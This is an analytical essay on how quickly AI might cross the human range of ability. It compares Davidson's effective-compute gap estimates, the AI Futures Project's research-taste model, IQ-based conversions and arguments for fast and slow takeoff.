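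Expertium, a writer on AI, wants everyone to stop drawing and sharing graphs that place AI and humans on one scale of intelligence. In a debate about whether GPT-4 was cleverer than the village idiot, one participant pointed out that it couldn't steer a clumsy body around a complicated place, as any villager can. Another replied that this was like calling a dolphin stupid because it can't climb trees. Both have a point, and they can't resolve the disagreement as long as "intelligence" covers both steering a body and writing an essay. However, rejecting such comparisons can go too far. A commenter on Expertium's post quoted Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that catching a machine in a mistake is only a petty triumph over that one machine.

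The same unevenness makes it hard to say whether takeoff has begun. Scholl pointed out that it hasn't by Christiano's definition. Doubling world output in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and the world economy grows by about 3 per cent. Another participant thought that takeoff had started under conditions nobody had modelled, with programs that already speed up programming and mathematics although they aren't generally intelligent. The reply was that Christiano expected merely powerful AI to transform the economy before extremely powerful AI arrived. If takeoff has begun while the world still looks so normal, Christiano would call it fast.

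### Fifty years or one?

AI takes fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein in the slow timeline and one year in the rescaled timeline. The crossings in the table took between one and a half and about three years, and the longest version of the mathematics crossing, from a reluctant student to nearly all of Tier 4, took four years and three months. Some of these crossings start above the average human. The student was probably better at mathematics than most adults, and even the weakest contest programmers can program, so the full step may have taken somewhat longer.

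The rescaled timeline's figure is much closer for these tests, at 1.5 to 4 times too short, while the slow timeline's is 12 to 33 times too long. Over the wider range, from the village idiot to Einstein, the rescaled timeline allows five years and the slow one seventy. Mathematics models took just under five years to go from schoolchildren's level to research problems. The match with the rescaled timeline is partly luck, since Alexander made up the spacing, and he dated the crossing to 2050 to 2055.

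None of these comparisons uses Einstein as its upper mark, though. An olympiad medallist solves problems set by someone else, while Einstein is famous for asking questions that other physicists hadn't thought to ask. If that ability is much harder to build than the ability to solve set problems, the last part of the crossing could take far longer than the part that tests can measure. But a defender of the slow timeline, in which the crossing lasts until the 2070s, would need a reason to expect decades of delay at the point where the tests run out. The rejected research papers show only that models hadn't reached Einstein's level by the middle of 2026.

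The choice of tests makes crossings look quicker than they typically are. People design AI tests to measure progress, so they pick problems that current models fail and the next few generations might solve. A task on which models make no progress for ten years attracts little attention and never produces a crossing time. The history of games has the opposite bias and makes crossings look slower, because nobody holds contests that a machine wins at the first attempt. Crossing times probably vary more than in either set of cases, with AI crossing the human range in months on some tasks and not yet reaching the bottom of it on others.

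## What do current takeoff models use as their baseline?

The best-known takeoff models measure progress in effective compute rather than by comparison with rats or chimps. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and the models use it to represent how much more AI needs to get from one kind of useful work to the next. This gives their scale a unit, which Alexander's points lacked. But someone still has to estimate how much effective compute separates weak human performance from strong, and the estimates rest partly on brain sizes, IQ scores and opinions about how much better the best researchers are.

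### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson admits that 20 per cent is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but AI might reach 5 per cent through one or two successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50 per cent it might already be transforming the world.

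Davidson's takeoff starts with AI that can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. Such AI is probably far better than most people at some tasks and hopeless at others, so this takeoff doesn't cover the same range as the one from the average human to Einstein. Bostrom's takeoff, from human level to superintelligence, begins only where Davidson's ends, and Davidson expects that later stage to take less than a year.

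He measures the gap as a ratio of effective compute. If AI that can do everything needs 10,000 times as much as AI that can do a fifth of everything, the gap is four orders of magnitude. His best guess is four, and he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

| Evidence | Size of the gap, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| What AI couldn't yet do in 2023 | Less than about 9 |
| Some tasks may need training on much longer stretches of work | More than 5 |
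| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 |
| Brain size and ability in humans and animals | About 2 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
| Davidson's overall estimate | About 4 |

The upper limit comes from Davidson's guess that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI able to do all the tasks would take 10^36 operations. He thought 10^27 wouldn't be enough for a fifth of the tasks, so the gap had to be less than nine orders of magnitude. His estimate from language models is more of an impression. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, for a total increase of 90,000 times, or about five orders of magnitude.

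Davidson's brain-size estimate draws on animals and human variation. He starts from data suggesting that a 10 per cent bigger brain adds about five IQ points. It takes 24 such increases to make a brain ten times as big, so a tenfold increase would add about 120 points, which he thinks is enough to cross the gap. An AI model ten times as big might need a hundred times as much training compute, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. If it needs only ten times as much, the gap is one order of magnitude.

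Five IQ points for each 10 per cent increase in brain size is about what the weak correlation between brain volume and test scores implies. But nobody has a brain ten times the normal size, and Davidson himself calls extending the rule that far "extrapolating heroically". A human brain is 3.75 times as heavy as a chimp's, so the same rule puts the chimp 69 points below the human average, at an IQ of 31. Alexander put it at almost exactly that point on his original scale. A rat's brain is 750 times lighter than a person's, which gives the rat an IQ of minus 247.

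The comparison with chimps still has some influence on Davidson's estimate. He says that a gap much larger than five orders of magnitude would be hard to reconcile with how intelligence varies with brain size in humans and chimps. Without that evidence, his best guess might rise from four orders of magnitude to about five, which would make the takeoff a quarter longer if progress continued at the same average speed.

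### From a gap to a number of years

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the time it takes to cross a gap of *G* orders of magnitude is

*G* / log₁₀(*c* × *a*) years,

where *c* is the yearly growth factor for training computation and *a* is the yearly gain from better algorithms. Suppose computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, and a gap of four takes 3.4 years.

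| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 | Gap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation 5×, algorithms 10× | 1.70 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 5.3 years |
| Computation 5×, algorithms 3× | 1.18 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 7.7 years |
| Computation 2×, algorithms 3× | 0.78 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 11.6 years |
| Davidson's simple model, without help from AI | 0.7, falling to 0.4 | 2–3 years | 8 years | about 20 years |
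| Each doubles every two and a half years | 0.24 | 8.3 years | 16.6 years | 37 years |

Epoch AI estimates that computation for leading models grows by up to fivefold. The estimate for algorithmic progress is much less certain, because researchers have to infer it from how well models perform. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by fitting a statistical model to benchmark scores, and gets results consistent with earlier work.

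Davidson assumed slower growth than this. In his simple model, companies first scale up quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to their biggest training run. Once they can't raise that share further, they have to wait for more and better chips and better algorithms. He assumed that algorithms would take two and a half years to double in efficiency, which he called conservative. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computation and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. With newer data, his model's median date for AI that can do everything moves from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

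In the table, the growth rate affects the time slightly more than the width of the gap does. Going from the fastest growth to the slowest multiplies the time by seven, while going from a gap of two to a gap of nine multiplies it by 4.5. The slow timeline allows fifty years between the average human and Einstein. For the gap to take that long to cross, effective compute would have to grow by only 20 per cent a year if the gap is four, or 51 per cent if it is nine, compared with 1,400 per cent when it grows fifteenfold a year.

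All this assumes that effective compute is a good measure of what AI can do. Epoch AI calls such inputs only rough proxies for ability and says that forecasters have to go on "vibes" to decide how much compute would match the world's best AI researchers, so the gap used in the division is a guess.

### Superintelligence in units of the human range

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to minimize its reliance on guesses about brains. It argues that benchmark trends are now better evidence, though it says the older method of comparing AI with the brain has a surprisingly good record. Its model begins with AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. AI then gets better at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill called research taste, until it matches the company's best researcher. After that, AI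 does all AI research, and the model estimates how quickly it reaches superintelligence.

The December 2025 model extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding would take. The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, calculated that assuming a plain exponential trend instead would move his date for automated coding from late 2029 to 2034. One critic found that varying this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

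It is also unclear how long a time horizon AI needs to automate coding. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) thought three years would be more than enough for most coding, whereas one version of the model requires 125 years. If horizons double every four months, AI takes nearly two years to get from three years to 125. One of the model's developers replied that the horizon is only used to set the effective compute required, and that brain comparisons could be used instead. Someone who distrusts time horizons could therefore return to the old biological estimate without changing the rest of the model.

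In 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for automated coding. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs to all three and say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The distance to superintelligence also depends on how wide the human range is, because the AI Futures Project defines superintelligence relative to that range. It calls an AI superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, it leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. On Alexander's original scale, Einstein is 100 points above the average human. A similar rule would put superintelligence 200 points above Einstein, which the slow timeline reaches in 2220. On the respaced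 scale, Einstein is two points above the average, so superintelligence is four points above Einstein and arrives in 2057.

The model measures these leads in standard deviations calculated from ranks, much as IQ tests do. It puts the best researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligent researcher is then 9.3 standard deviations above the median, which on a bell curve is about one researcher in 140 billion billion. The definition therefore relies on a hypothetical unlimited supply of researchers from parallel Earths, but nobody can observe how good the best of them would be.

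### How much better are the best researchers?

To get from ranks to research progress, the model needs to say how much a standard deviation of taste is worth. It assumes that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one, and that every standard deviation multiplies the value by the same factor. For someone *s* standard deviations above the median, research taste is

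3.7^(*s* / 3.1).

At 9.3 standard deviations above the median, taste is about 51 times the median value (3.7 cubed). A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had no idea whether someone that far above the median would find research ideas fifty times as good.

Another participant answered with a survey of twelve people. If taste rises exponentially, a standard deviation should raise it by the same proportion near the top as nearer the middle. The survey compared the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. An exact exponential would give a ratio of 1, and the median ratio was 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for a population of 100. The participant also pointed out that the model caps taste, so growth eventually falls below the exponential, which is meant to be a good approximation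 only around the human range.

That is a fair answer for the human range, if taken with the reply's own "huge grain of salt". But we can't infer from twelve people's impressions of their colleagues what happens at three times the distance from the median colleague to the best one. The ceiling makes the extrapolation less extreme, but its position is a guess.

The model also includes an estimate of how fast AI's taste improves. The AI Futures Project based this on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various past measures, so the forecast depends directly on crossing times like those for games and benchmarks. In the median case, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute. Going from the median researcher to the best takes log₂ 3.7, or 1.89, doublings of taste, which requires 7.6 doublings of effective compute, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute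 grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, AI would go from median to best in about two years, even without speeding up its own development.

Two years is close to the one year between the average human and Einstein in Alexander's rescaled timeline, but the two years start from the median researcher at a leading AI company, who is already far above average. However, progress up to that researcher's level needn't depend on taste at all.

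Researchers have only begun to test research taste directly. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. It says the work led one of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, to expect faster improvement. Models do worse where the only check is expert opinion. In 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals, the best model agreed with the experts' considered judgment 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for experienced researchers and 50 per cent for guessing. So AI may already have reached the top of the human range where experiments can settle the question, but still be well short of it elsewhere.

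### How much effective compute is an IQ point worth?

Another argument converts IQ directly into effective compute, without going through researchers. AI's success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10 to 90 per cent as effective compute grows about tenfold. Similarly, people's chance of answering a given IQ test question correctly rises from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 IQ points. If the two curves match, 50 IQ points are equivalent to one order of magnitude of effective compute. Nearly everyone has an IQ between 55 and 145, so the human range covers 90 points, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which AI would cross in about eighteen months.

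This is only a rough estimate. If an order of magnitude corresponds to 25 to 100 IQ points, the range is between 0.9 and 3.6 orders of magnitude wide, and AI crosses it in nine months to three years.

Davidson's brain figures agree with it fairly well. They give 120 points for a brain ten times as big. If a model ten times as big needs a hundred times as much training, each order of magnitude of training is worth 60 points, and the human range is one and a half orders of magnitude wide. The two estimates use different data, but both assume that intelligence rises with the logarithm of the inputs, and both are wrong if it doesn't.

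Matching the curves is also doubtful. A benchmark contains easy and hard questions, so AI's score on the whole test rises more gradually than its chance of answering any one of them, but the IQ figure is for single questions. If AI needs only half an order of magnitude to master a single question, 50 IQ points also correspond to half an order of magnitude, and the human range is half as wide. Benchmark designers also try to choose questions that AI won't master too quickly, so the width of the benchmark curve partly reflects their choices.

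A more direct check is to give models an IQ test, as Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project does with questions that aren't online. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. The argument from matching curves predicts nearly 60 points a year. At 15 points a year, AI would take six years to gain 90 points, and effective compute would grow by seven orders of magnitude in that time.

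The lower figure seems more useful for predicting when AI will match people at everything, because that depends on its weak abilities as well as its strong ones. Defenders of the higher figure can argue that models' uneven abilities slow the rise in their average score, and they may be right about the underlying trend. The AI Futures Project's estimate for researchers is between the two, at about 20 points per order of magnitude if we count a standard deviation of taste as 15 points.

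These estimates of the width of the human range vary from one to seven orders of magnitude, but at current growth rates, crossing it would still take only between a little under a year and six years.

### When AI speeds up its own development

So far the rate of progress has stayed fixed. It needn't, because AI can help with the research that improves AI, and this would shorten the crossing whatever the width of the gap. Davidson's model shows how. Suppose AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks. People can then concentrate on what is left, which raises output by a factor of at least

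1 / (1 − *x*).

AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. Under Davidson's guess about the strength of that bottleneck, output can be multiplied by at most the cube of the same expression. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between four and 64.

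In his full model, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about twelve years if AI doesn't help with research or economic growth, and about five if it does. When he lets all the uncertain inputs vary, the median falls to about three years. According to Open Philanthropy's report, part of this last reduction comes from simulations with smaller gaps, so feedback alone doesn't account for the three-year figure.

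Faster software research alone has a smaller effect. In the example with fivefold growth in computation, suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Algorithms then make two years' worth of improvement each year, which is ninefold instead of threefold, and a gap of four orders of magnitude takes 2.4 years to close instead of 3.4. To halve the time, AI would have to speed up growth in computation as well, or more than double the pace of algorithmic progress.

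In the AI Futures Model, the outcome depends on a race between AI's improving taste and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take

2^(β / *m* − 1)

times as long as the one before. With the AI Futures Project's median values, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20 per cent longer and there is no runaway acceleration. In 38 per cent of its simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

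Small changes to the assumptions about human researchers can reverse the result. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Lifland had raised his value for how fast AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the best researchers' advantage from 3.7 to 4 times the median. If nothing else changes, each doubling then takes only 7 per cent longer than the last. Kokotajlo uses 3 and about 4, which in the same formula make each doubling 11 per cent shorter than the last. Both sets of values are plausible readings of very little evidence, but Lifland's give a gradual takeoff and Kokotajlo's an accelerating one.

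Another change in 2026 had the opposite effect, making takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The earlier takeoff model applied every software improvement immediately, but in practice a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits. The updated version simulates that training run.

### Has the acceleration started?

People who work with AI say it helps them a good deal. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR asked about value because people tend to answer in terms of speed, which exaggerates the benefit. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display that would have taken days by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

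The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The two surveys aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one used a different kind of average. Kokotajlo thinks the true speedup is about 2 times. He takes 1.04 times as something like a lower limit, based on a METR study that found gains of 4 to 20 per cent. That study probably underestimated the gains, because the people who expected most from AI were less willing to take part.

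Research also speeds up less than coding does. If coding takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI makes it four times as fast, the project takes 70 per cent as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.4. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.7. Experiments still need computing power, and somebody has to decide which ones to run. This may be why Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its overall progress, even though its employees report that AI speeds up their coding.

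Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress clearly sped up on several measures, seemingly around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It adds that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have seen the same speedup. Kokotajlo thinks the cause is less likely to be AI doing research on AI than companies starting to spend much more on reinforcement learning, the method that rewards models for successful attempts. That boost would be temporary, because spending on one part of training can't keep growing faster than the total.

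The models can predict that the feedback will start even if it hasn't yet. Their shortest crossings require AI progress to speed up at some point, and so far there is stronger evidence that programmers' daily work has sped up than that AI progress as a whole has.

### Could a new design skip the climb?

Measuring progress in effective compute assumes that developers will keep improving roughly the methods they already have. Davidson says so explicitly, and he made his own forecast wider than his model's in both directions, partly to allow for the sudden jumps and delays that the model leaves out. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and the brain, expects a sudden jump and argues for this view in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*.

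Byrnes starts from the human cortex. People have the same kind of brain their ancestors used to hunt and gather, yet they have taught themselves algebra, founded companies and gone to the Moon. Evolution didn't prepare them for any of these specifically, so he infers that the brain uses a fairly simple and very powerful method of learning, which researchers haven't yet found. He doesn't think language models use it. They get much of their ability from imitating what people have written, while a brain can work out things that nobody has written down.

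If researchers did find the method, the first systems to use it would look unimpressive beside language models. Byrnes thinks that once they showed any real promise, reaching superintelligence would take very little further work, perhaps zero to thirty person-years. Fifteen people could do thirty person-years of work in two years. AI wouldn't need to improve itself to get there, because the learning method would already be most of what was needed.

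This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain opened up many fields at once. Christiano's reply applies here too. He argues that if a far more powerful method were within reach, the enormous rewards should already have led somebody to find a weaker version. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but he points out that good ideas sometimes go unused for years, as wheels on suitcases did.

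Far fewer people were trying to improve suitcases than are trying to improve AI. A new learning method would probably also work badly at first, as neural networks did for decades, and thousands of researchers would start improving it as soon as it showed promise. That could still be quick, but people would notice. The cortex shows that an efficient general learner is possible, but not that an engineer can get from a poor copy to a good one in thirty person-years, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune the details.

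Language models may also get there before a new method does. It was easier to argue that they would stall without one when Byrnes wrote his essay, before they solved research-level mathematics. His argument is still a reason to think takeoff could be faster than the shortest time in a compute-based table. It doesn't support the slow timeline, because in his scenario AI passes through the human range almost immediately.

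### Who still expects it to take decades?

Even the widest gap in the table takes less than eight years to cross at the growth rates in the main example. Anyone who expects it to take decades has to believe either that growth will slow sharply or that AI lacks something that increasing effective compute won't supply.

Some modellers see a modest chance that takeoff will last decades. Davidson gives a 10 per cent probability that going from 20 to 100 per cent automation takes more than twenty years. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI takes over AI research but progress then fizzles out, and superintelligence is delayed until more computing power is available. The project also expects growth in computation to slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and investment. As the bottom row of the table shows, closing a gap of nine orders of magnitude would take 37 years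 if computation and algorithms each doubled only every two and a half years.

A shortage of good training data could also slow progress in fields where developers can't check answers automatically. In geology or town planning, developers may have to wait for experiments or real-world events. This is a reason to expect slow progress at the top of the range in some fields, but not for any particular number of years.

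The forecaster Ege Erdil argued in 2025 for timelines of several decades. He thought AI still lacked many of the abilities ordinary jobs require, and that computing power couldn't keep growing at its recent pace for long enough to supply them all. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both mainly forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability, and reaching it late doesn't by itself imply a slow takeoff.

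In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a timeline of decades on different grounds. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology, rearrange their work around it and satisfy safety rules. They also reject the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. Davidson's model omits most of these delays because it measures what AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has put it to work. AI could therefore cross his gap in three years while the economy took thirty to adopt the technology.
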